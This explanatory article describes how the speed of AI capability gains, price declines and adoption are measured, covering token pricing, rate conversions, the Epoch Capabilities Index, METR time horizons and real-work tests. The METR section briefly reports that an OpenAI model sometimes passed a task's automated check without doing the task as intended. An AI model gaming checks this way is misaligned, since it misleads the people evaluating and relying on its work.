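# How fast generative AI improves, gets cheaper and spreads, and how these rates are measured

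## What is measured, and in what units

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces text, computer code, images or other content on request. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Learning to do this lets them answer questions, write code and work through problems. Each year, these models score higher on tests, and reaching a given score costs less. Cheaper and freely downloadable models later gain abilities that first appeared in the most expensive ones.

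Estimates of how fast generative AI improves, gets cheaper and spreads vary widely. Published estimates of how fast it gets cheaper, for example, range from less than 2x to 900x a year. Most of that gap exists because the estimates describe different quantities, over different periods, in different units.

### How a model is trained, run and sold

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text, usually a few letters or a short word. The model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the developer feeds it text and adjusts the weights so that it predicts the next token better. Later rounds of training reward it for following instructions and reaching correct answers. All of this happens before customers use the model. Development at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date, now costs billions of dollars,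 according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026).

Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects much of the data in this field, points out that inference is a variable cost, because somebody pays for it at every use and harder tasks often need longer outputs.

Providers list prices per million tokens, with a higher rate for output (the text the model writes) than for input (the text a customer sends). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed GPT-6 Astra, then the company's flagship, at $10 for input and $50 for output. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the GPT-5.6 models, cost $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. According to the pricing guide LLM Suite, output costs more because a model can process all the input tokens in parallel but has to produce output tokens one at a time, each with a full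 pass through the model.

Since late 2024 many models have also produced reasoning tokens, which are intermediate working before the answer. Customers pay for these at the output rate even when the provider hides them. For example, a question of 1,000 tokens might lead to 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer. On GPT-6 Astra the input costs 1 cent and the 2,200 output tokens cost 11 cents, so the task costs 12 cents. Without the reasoning it would cost 2 cents. On Luna the same task, with reasoning, costs about 0.3 cents. The cost per task is the number of input and output tokens, each multiplied by its price, so a model with a low price per token can still have a high cost per task if it uses enough tokens.

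Even one model has several prices. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal rate to reread input the model has recently processed, half for jobs that can wait, and double for fast service. Researchers who want a single number usually blend the posted rates. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, weights three parts input to one part output, which gives $20 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra and $0.45 for Luna. This blend can be far off for a particular use. At $20 per million, the 3,200 tokens in the example above would cost 6.4 cents, about half the real bill. Nor does a single price describe the whole market, since input prices in the data of *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) run from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens.

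Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models, and any hosting company can sell access to them. Atlas Cloud, one such host, lists the open-weight GLM-5.2 at $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output in its *Billing Examples* (2026).

Researchers measure how good a model is by scoring it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks. Price studies often use GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. Running *OSWorld*, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, can cost thousands of dollars per model, so *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a later version, runs each model only once.

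Because the best models eventually get nearly everything right on any one test, Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its scale is arbitrary, like that of Celsius. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Globaia, which charts the index, cautions that only the distance between two models is meaningful. A rise from 140 to 154 is therefore a gain of 14 points and should not be described as "10% more capable".

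A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, in November 2026 the institute tried six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from its own office. None met the institute's standard for an employee.

### Four quantities that people confuse

The best score at any cost is the highest score any model has reached by a given date, regardless of price. A developer can raise it by spending more on training or on longer answers. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues argue in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that much recent progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on more expensive models, so scores alone may misrepresent how much performance a dollar buys.

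The cost of a fixed score is the lowest cost at which any model reaches that score on a given date. The lowest costs for all scores make up the cost frontier.

The lag is the time between when any model first reaches a score and when a model of another class first does, such as an open-weight model or one small enough for a home computer. Epoch AI (2026) described a short lag when it wrote that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 was closing in on American frontier models only months older.

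The last quantity is use, the share of people or firms that work with these systems. Researchers have to measure it from surveys or usage records, because no catalogue of models includes it.

A hypothetical market of six models, all of which remain available at their original prices, shows how far the four can diverge.

| Model | Released | Weights | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January, year 1 | Closed | 50 | $0.80 |
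| B | January, year 2 | Closed | 60 | $1.00 |
| C | January, year 2 | Open | 50 | $0.20 |
| D | October, year 2 | Open | 60 | $0.25 |
| E | January, year 3 | Closed | 70 | $3.00 |
| F | January, year 3 | Closed | 60 | $0.10 |

Suppose also that 20% of firms use AI in January of year 2, and 24% a year later.

Over those twelve months, the best score rises by 10 points, from B's 60 to E's 70. The lowest cost of scoring 60 falls tenfold, from $1.00 with B to $0.10 with F, while the price per task of the best available model triples. AI therefore becomes ten times cheaper or three times more expensive that year, depending on whether one tracks a fixed score or the best model. Open-weight models took twelve months to match a score of 50 (from A to C) and nine months to match 60 (from B to D), so the lag shortens by a quarter. Use grows by four percentage points.

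No model in the table changes its price, so a statistician who tracked each model's own price would find no change. The simple average cost of the models on sale rises from $0.67 to $0.89 per task because E is so expensive.

Total spending is another quantity, and it can rise while prices fall. Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token had dropped by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Spending is also a poor measure of the number of users, since a firm that already uses AI can double its bill without any new firm adopting AI.

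### Converting one rate into another

Authors report the same speed in several ways. Suppose that a price divides by F each year. F is the yearly factor, and "13x cheaper a year" means F = 13. The log rate r is the natural logarithm of F, and everything else follows from it:

- r = ln F
- percentage fall over a year = 1 − e^(−r), which is the same as 1 − 1/F
- percentage fall over a quarter = 1 − e^(−r/4)
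- halving time in years = ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r

The 13x is an estimate by Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, for the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. Its log rate is ln 13, or 2.56. A quarter of that is 0.64, and e^(−0.64) is 0.53, so after three months the price stands at 53% of where it began, a fall of 47%. The halving time is 0.693 / 2.56 = 0.27 years, or about 3.2 months. Over the full year the fall is 92%. (Quarterly falls compound, which is why nobody should multiply 47% by four. The result would be a fall of 188%.)

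Zhu's main estimate is that the quality-adjusted price per token falls at a log rate of 0.51 a year. Since e^(−0.51) is about 0.60, the price falls by about 40% a year, or by a factor of 1.67.

| Yearly factor | Fall over a year | Fall over a quarter | Halving time | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67x | 40% | 12% | 16.3 months | 0.51 |
| 2x | 50% | 16% | 12 months | 0.69 |
| 9x | 88.9% | 42% | 3.8 months | 2.20 |
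| 13x | 92.3% | 47% | 3.2 months | 2.56 |
| 900x | 99.9% | 82% | 1.2 months | 6.80 |

The choice of unit changes how large a disagreement looks. Price declines of 13x and 900x are nearly the same as percentages (92.3% and 99.9%), but as factors they differ about 69-fold. Log rates are the fairest basis for comparison because their ratio is how many times as often one price halves as another. For example, prices falling at a log rate of 2.56 halve five times as often as prices falling at a log rate of 0.51.

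Log rates also add, so if the price per token falls at a log rate of 1.0 while the number of tokens per task grows at 0.4, the cost per task falls at 0.6. Equivalently, tokens become 2.7x cheaper, each task uses 1.5x as many, and the task becomes 1.8x cheaper.

Growth rates convert the same way, with a doubling time in place of the halving time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in the computation used to train frontier language models at 5x a year, which is a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year.

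A total price decline is meaningful only alongside the period it covers. The price of performance at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in about two years, according to Stanford figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Because yearly declines multiply, the yearly factor is the square root of 280, about 17x, rather than half of it. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports a larger decline of 600-fold, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That decline took 56 months, so the yearly factor is only 3.9x, and it compares two models of very different quality.

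### Fitting a trend, and how much a short one can bear

A price that falls by the same percentage every month follows an exponential trend. On an ordinary chart, it drops steeply and then appears to flatten out near zero. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, it forms a straight line whose slope is the log rate. Researchers also fit the line on the log scale because it measures errors relative to the price. On an ordinary scale, a 10-cent error counts the same whether a model costs $37.50 or $0.20 per million tokens, although it is trivial in the first case and half the price in the second.

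Capability gains are usually reported in points a year rather than factors a year. Epoch AI fits a straight line, on an ordinary scale, to the best ECI score over time since September 2024, and the line rises 14 points a year. Taking logarithms of the scores would make no sense because the zero of the index is arbitrary. So nobody can say whether AI improves faster than it gets cheaper, because points a year and factors a year have no common unit.

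Any two prices at different dates give a yearly rate, and software will fit a line to three or four without complaint. Whether the result deserves belief is another matter. In March 2025 Epoch AI listed the cheapest models to reach various scores over time. To match what Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored on GPQA Diamond, the list has four entries:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, June 2024, $6.00 per million tokens
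- Gemini 1.5 Pro, September 2024, $2.19
- DeepSeek-V3, December 2024, $0.48
- Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025, $0.18

A straight line fitted to the natural logarithms of these prices falls by about 5.5 a year, which is a 250-fold fall in price. The observed fall was 33-fold in seven and a half months, and the rest is extrapolation to a full year. The estimate also depends heavily on individual models: it drops to about 130x a year without Gemini 2.0 Flash and rises to roughly 800x without Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As log rates, those are 4.9 and 6.7, which is a narrower spread but still a wide one for removing a single model. The four prices show that this level of performance became much cheaper very quickly, but they are not enough to estimate the yearly factor even to within a factor of two, and they give almost no information about the year after. Epoch, whose own results ranged from 9x to 900x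 a year, similarly noted that the fastest falls were all recent, so it was less clear that they would last.

Even a large set of prices can give an imprecise rate if prices change in jumps. Zhu has 21,024 posted prices, but the main estimate covers only 19 months, and two of those months account for half of the total decline. The 95% interval around the log rate of 0.51 therefore runs from 0.11 to 0.89, or from a fall of 10% a year to one of 59%. Roodman and Bye are better placed, with about three years of detailed data, but their 13x figure averages a fast drop soon after a score is first reached and a slower one later. It therefore understates the fall for a brand-new capability and overstates it for a two-year-old one.

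## How fast capability scores rise

Any estimate of how fast AI gets cheaper at a given score depends on what that score measures. Many studies use a single benchmark because the result is easy to check and explain. But scores on one benchmark only separate models within a limited range of ability, and the best models now pass through that range in a year or two.

### Why one benchmark is a poor yardstick

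A percentage score has a floor and a ceiling. On a test with four options per question, random guessing gets 25% right, as Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes, so a weak model and a very weak one can both score near 25%. Two models that answer almost everything correctly also get similar scores, even if one is far more capable. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best models have reached this point, which tends to happen within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*.

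Scores on two recent benchmarks rose faster than most. When Epoch released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, the best score was about 0.5% at its release in March 2026, and OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra that September. OpenAI ran the model with software that included memory-management features the company had designed. With the standard software of ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, the model scored 62.7%. The six-month rise was very large with either setup, but the difference in software accounted for about 37 points of the higher score.

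Benchmarks also contain mistakes. If the answer key is wrong on a tenth of the questions, a perfect model scores about 90%, and a model that scores higher probably had access to the key. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected edition of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch also reviews other organisations' benchmarks, and in October Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that three of four newly graded ones were flawed.

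Finally, developers can train models specifically for the test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to coaching a high school student for the SAT, which raises the score by more than the underlying ability. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind the frontier than their scores suggest.

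### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI gets around the floor and the ceiling because its benchmarks differ in difficulty. Epoch developed the underlying model with researchers from Google DeepMind, and has also used it to estimate how quickly training methods become more efficient. It resembles the statistics behind school exams, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is:

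- expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2 per ECI point, a model would score about 2% at a capability of 130, 12% at 140, 50% at 150, 88% at 160 and 98% at 170. Moving from 140 to 150 therefore adds 38 percentage points to the score, while moving from 160 to 170 adds only 10.

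Nobody can observe C, D or a directly, so Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the benchmark scores. This works because some models have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose an older model scores 50% on test 1 and 12% on test 2, and both tests have a slope of 0.2. Test 2 must then be about ten points harder. If a newer model that never took test 1 scores 50% on test 2, it must be about ten points more capable than the older one. A chain of such comparisons connects models from 2022 with models from 2026, even though they have almost no useful tests in common.

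Epoch AI currently joins 41 benchmarks in this way, leaving out any model with fewer than four results. It calculates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores instead of setting it by hand. For instance, one version of GPT-5 mini, with an ECI of about 142, scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath. The model's capability is the same in both cases, so FrontierMath must be harder.

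Epoch estimates all ECI scores together, so a model's score can change when Epoch adds results for other models. GPT-5 nano has an ECI of 138.8 in one Epoch table and 139.8 in another. A one-point change doesn't matter much for a trend over several years, but it matters when ranking two models half a point apart.

A score near 50% is far more informative than one near 100%. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified version of the index in which a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The uncertainty is about five times larger at 95% because the curve there is only about a fifth as steep as at 50%.

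On the same curve, GPT-6 Astra's score of 98% would imply an ECI of about 181, with an error of nearly ten points. Epoch's full index put the model at 167. The gap is larger than the error, which suggests that models have improved faster at hard mathematics than at most other things. The comparison is rough, because Epoch revised the problem set and meant the simplified curve only as an illustration. Averaging over subjects hides such uneven progress, and Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

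### The revision of November 2026

On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI switched the ECI to a Bayesian model. It says the main benefits are better-justified estimates of uncertainty and direct comparisons between AI models.

A conventional fit finds the one set of values that best matches the scores. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, and weights each combination by how well it predicts the scores. This gives a distribution for each model's capability, which helps when two models are close. In an earlier edition of the index, Gemini 3 Pro had an ECI of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, and GPT-5.2 had 152.0, with an interval from 149.0 to 157.0. The overlap alone doesn't show how likely it is that Gemini 3 Pro is ahead, because a mistake about the difficulty of a test that both models took would move both estimates in the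 same direction. In a Bayesian model, that probability is the weighted share of combinations in which Gemini 3 Pro comes out higher.

Even after the revision, a single number may not be enough. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an outside rebuild of the index, divides capability into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out multi-step tasks) and older question-and-answer tests. Models now score higher than every human group on scientific knowledge, though this may reflect breadth of recall more than an ability to do science. Human experts still lead on fluid intelligence. Four of the rebuild's ten runs settled on a different solution, which moves some of its forecast dates by months or years.

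### Fourteen points a year

The ECI has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without this kind of reasoning have improved 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a gain of 14 points raises a model's score from 20% to 80%, and a gain of 6 points raises it from 20% to about 45%. Going from 5% to 95% requires 29 points, which takes about two years at the faster rate and five at the slower one. This fits with how quickly benchmarks now saturate.

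The table shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet and some models that led the index, with values from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch uses them to fix the scale.

| Model | Released | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3 to 122.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 | 125.2 to 134.0 |
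| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.4 | 130.8 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |

The zero of this scale is arbitrary because only the difference between C and D in the formula affects the predicted score. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every capability and every difficulty, the predicted scores would not change. GPT-5 would then be at 50 and GPT-4 at 25.8, a ratio of nearly two, while on the published scale GPT-5 is only 19% higher, so it is meaningless to say that capability "doubled" on this scale.

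Comparing two speeds is easier to defend. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, so one can say that 14 points a year is more than twice as fast as 6. But this too depends on the modelling assumptions. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where such assumptions determine the size of the intervals. If the true relation between capability and score isn't the assumed S-shaped curve, the scale may be stretched in some places and squeezed in others. Two indices can then rank models in the same order but put different distances between them.

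### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with a unit that everyone understands. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and finds out how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs a model on the tasks many times, records which attempts succeed, and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same S shape as the one behind the ECI. The difference is that the difficulty of each task comes from a person's working time rather than from the scores of other models. If t is the time a person needs for the task, then:

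- chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b determines how steeply success falls with task length, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length t at which the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is shorter, because a model is more reliable on shorter tasks. It equals h divided by 4^(1/b), so for b = 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, comes close to this case. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and Naam puts its 80% horizon at about four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. With h = 16 hours and b = 1, the model would succeed on 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. These lengths are how long the tasks take humans, and the model may finish much sooner.

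A time horizon has a true zero, so its growth can be described by a doubling time, which depends on the period measured. The figures below come mainly from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Estimates for the longest period vary slightly.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 to 207 days | About 3.5x |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17x |

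The three periods overlap, so the measurements aren't independent. The 89-day figure is the riskiest to extrapolate because it is based on the fewest models and the shortest period.

In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. This changes the trend very little, because a 20% fall is about a third of one doubling, and horizons that double every 89 days double more than eight times in two years. If only the newest model's horizon had fallen by 20%, the doubling time would have risen to about 93 days.

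A shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and the best models now succeed at most of its tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to add because skilled people have to spend days on each one. METR considers any reading above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it evaluated in June 2026, depended heavily on how it scored cheating. The model sometimes passed a task's automatic check without doing the task as intended. The estimate was 11 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Another way of scoring them gave 71 hours. The highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or over a year of progress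 even at 89 days per doubling. METR doesn't regard the figures as robust.

The time horizon and the ECI agree about the recent pace. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023. The agreement is reassuring, but the two measures aren't fully independent, since both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can grade.

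Some forecasters use the five-point rule to estimate horizons that METR can no longer measure. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, applied it to Anthropic's index of its own models. According to Naam, Todd estimated that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

### Do the scores carry over to real work?

Naam mainly argues that such numbers are far too high for actual work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published data on how often their models succeed at tasks inside the companies. Naam uses these data to calculate an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Converting ECI scores into METR horizons gives estimates 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one.

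Part of this gap arises because METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer takes on a task, while an expert who already knows the project might need only a tenth of that time. That could explain a factor of ten, but the gap is a factor of 33. Real tasks also have vague instructions, broken tools and requirements that nobody wrote down. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests, but the gap remained.

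If horizons on real work doubled as fast as those on benchmarks, a 33x gap would mean a delay of just under two years. Naam thinks real-work horizons double more slowly, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much less between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This is weaker evidence than the gap itself, because it covers only a few months at one company and because staff may give models harder work as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate even as capability rises.

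Epoch AI has tested models on its own work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes picking tasks that staff do regularly and repeatedly checking how well AI handles them. In the first attempt, AI failed every task. For a larger trial in October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65% on Epoch's grading rubric. That doesn't mean they could take over 65% of the jobs, because an article that meets two-thirds of the requirements may still be unpublishable.

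*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of Epoch's standard in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a new standard for complex professional work and reports a gain of 6.2 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on the company's own test of long projects. The two accounts are compatible because OpenAI compares the model with its predecessor, while Epoch compares it with a person to judge whether it is good enough to hire.

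Epoch's trial used only 11 tasks from one research institute, so it provides little evidence about nursing or accountancy. Two rounds a month apart also aren't enough to work out a yearly rate. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety runs with the data company Scale AI, is a better source for that. It consists of 240 paid jobs that freelancers had done on the platform Upwork, which took people 29 hours on average. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the headline figure is the share of jobs on which the AI's work is at least as good (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

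On a test of real freelance jobs, the best AI system scored 2.5% in October 2025. The record was 15.8% by July 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on 10 November, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). The score doubled about every three months, as fast as METR's fastest trend, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI improves only on artificial tests. However, some of the gain came from better software around the models, and a score above 40% can double at most once more. The test also leaves out projects that run for months and communication with clients.

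Scores are much lower on a newer test, GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they chose these fields because they expect frontier models to matter most there. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reported that at the test's launch in early November, the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks, and every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some models' scores. GPT-6 Astra came third but would have come first without the three fields where the filters intervened, so the score partly reflects what a model is allowed to do.

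These tests suggest that benchmark scores overstate how much real work a model can do alone, often by a lot. They give much less clear evidence of how fast models are improving. The Remote Labor Index suggests very fast progress, while OpenAI's internal data suggest slower progress, and neither covers a long period.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes the most careful case for a speed-up. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date, to each of four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. To avoid favouring curves that only fit past data well, it fitted each curve to the earlier data alone and checked how well it predicted the next six months.

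A single straight line fit the data poorly on three of the four measures. The best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The result held up when Epoch changed how it selected the models. But several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so we can't tell from the data whether the pace changed once or keeps increasing. These two possibilities would lead to very different forecasts.

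WeirdML V2 was the exception, with no sign of acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers have not recently trained for. The data also include only about a year from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

A more serious limitation is that the other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, so the models should improve most in these subjects. Epoch acknowledges that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose quality is harder to check.

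The size and date of the change are also uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI became 90% faster in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon became 40% faster in October 2024. The first reasoning model came out five months after April, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation if the April date is right. That date may well be wrong, because GPT-4 was unusually far ahead when it appeared in March 2023 and other developers spent much of the following year catching up, which makes the period just before the change look slow. GPT-4's score also has an interval of 18 points, so the earlier trend is much less certain than the later one.

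Even so, the best score rose by about 22 points from May 2024 to November 2025, after rising six or seven points in the 14 months before, and the choice of starting date can't explain a difference that large. There is strong evidence that progress in programming and mathematics sped up, by a factor of between 1.4 and 3. For other kinds of work, nobody has a long enough series of scores to know whether it did.

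It is unclear whether a second speed-up has begun. METR estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the change. Naam objects that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the speed-up. The best public models show no such speed-up. From Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the highest ECI rose by 13 points, or about 16 a year, which is within the margin of error of the trend since 2024.

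## The cheapest model that reaches a fixed score

A customer who wants science questions answered to a certain standard usually needs only the cheapest model that meets it, and would like to know how much cheaper such a model will be next year. Four studies since 2024 have tried to estimate how fast this price falls. Their estimates range from about 5x to 900x a year, although all four start from the same idea.

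### How the calculation works

The researcher picks a benchmark and a score, for example the 33% that GPT-4 achieved on GPQA Diamond. The researcher then goes through later models in order of release and writes down each one that scores at least 33% and costs less than every model already on the list. Epoch AI found six, counting GPT-4 itself:

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
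| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Claude 3 Opus, which came out on the same day as Haiku, also scored at least 33%. It is missing from the list because it cost $30.

The last step is to take the natural logarithm of each price and fit a straight line over time. Here the line falls by about 3.7 a year, and e^3.7 is about 40, so the price of reaching GPT-4's score fell by a factor of about 40 a year. The decline was uneven, with prices dropping 288-fold in the first 14 months and then 8% in the next seven.

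The fitting method can also change the result a great deal. An ordinary regression treats the dates as exact and measures how far each price lies above or below the line. A reversed regression treats the prices as exact and measures how early or late each model came, and a third method splits the error between the two. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* applies all three to the same data from Aider Polyglot, a programming benchmark. The ordinary regression gives a halving time of 2.4 months, the reversed one 1.0 month and the compromise 1.4 months, which correspond to yearly price falls of about 31x, 3,200x and 365x. All three methods would agree if the points lay exactly on a line, so the differences reflect how scattered the points are.

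### The first estimates, and the choice of threshold

Guido Appenzeller of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, estimated in November 2024 that the price of a given level of performance was falling about 10x a year. Epoch's data show a similar rate for models that match GPT-3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of school and university subjects. In November 2021, using a model with that score cost $60 per million tokens. By October 2024, the cheapest model to match it cost $0.07, a fall of 10.5x a year.

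In March 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI extended the approach to several score thresholds on each of six benchmarks. Their range of price falls, 9x to 900x a year, became the most widely quoted result in the field. Five of their thresholds show how much the rate depends on the threshold chosen. The yearly falls below come from straight lines fitted to the logarithms of Epoch's prices.

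| Score to match | Period | First and last price | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on MMLU (43.9%) | Nov 2021 to Oct 2024 | $60.00, $0.07 | 12x |
| GPT-3.5 on MMLU (64.8%) | Nov 2022 to Oct 2024 | $20.00, $0.07 | 16x |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU (68%) | Mar 2023 to Oct 2024 | $2.00, $0.07 | 9x |
| GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond (33%) | Mar 2023 to Dec 2024 | $37.50, $0.12 | 40x |
| GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond (53%) | May 2024 to Dec 2024 | $7.50, $0.12 | 880x |

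The thresholds for GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo are only three points apart, and the same later models reach both. The two lists differ only in one early price, $20 for GPT-3.5 in November 2022. Including it raises the yearly fall in price from 9x to 16x.

The estimate of 880x a year, the top of Epoch's range, comes from four models over seven months. It relies heavily on Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that scored 53%, exactly the score it had to match. If Phi 4 had scored one point lower, the next models on the list would have been DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the estimated price decline would have been about 150x a year. One point on GPQA Diamond is only about two of its 198 questions, so the 880x estimate is too fragile to base a forecast on.

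Taking the threshold from a leading model also biases the measured rate of decline upward. The first model to reach the score is usually large, new and expensive, and every later entry on the list is cheaper by definition. A study that starts with that first model therefore captures the steepest part of the price decline, and little else if it covers a short period. This is one reason the highest rates in Epoch's table are for the most recent thresholds.

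Very low thresholds have their own problems. GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond is only eight percentage points above random guessing, so a cheap model can match it with little knowledge of science. By late 2024, the models that passed the lowest thresholds were also close to the cheapest on sale, and their prices had little room to fall.

The right threshold depends on the question. Someone planning a simple application, such as sorting customer emails, needs the rate at which prices fall for a score that models reached years ago. Prices fall much faster for newly reached scores, and that rate is the relevant one for estimating when a capability that is now expensive will become affordable.

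### Why the price per token stopped being enough

Appenzeller and the Epoch team measured prices per token. This worked well enough while most models answered straight away and in roughly the same number of words, but the number of tokens per answer began to vary enormously when reasoning models came out.

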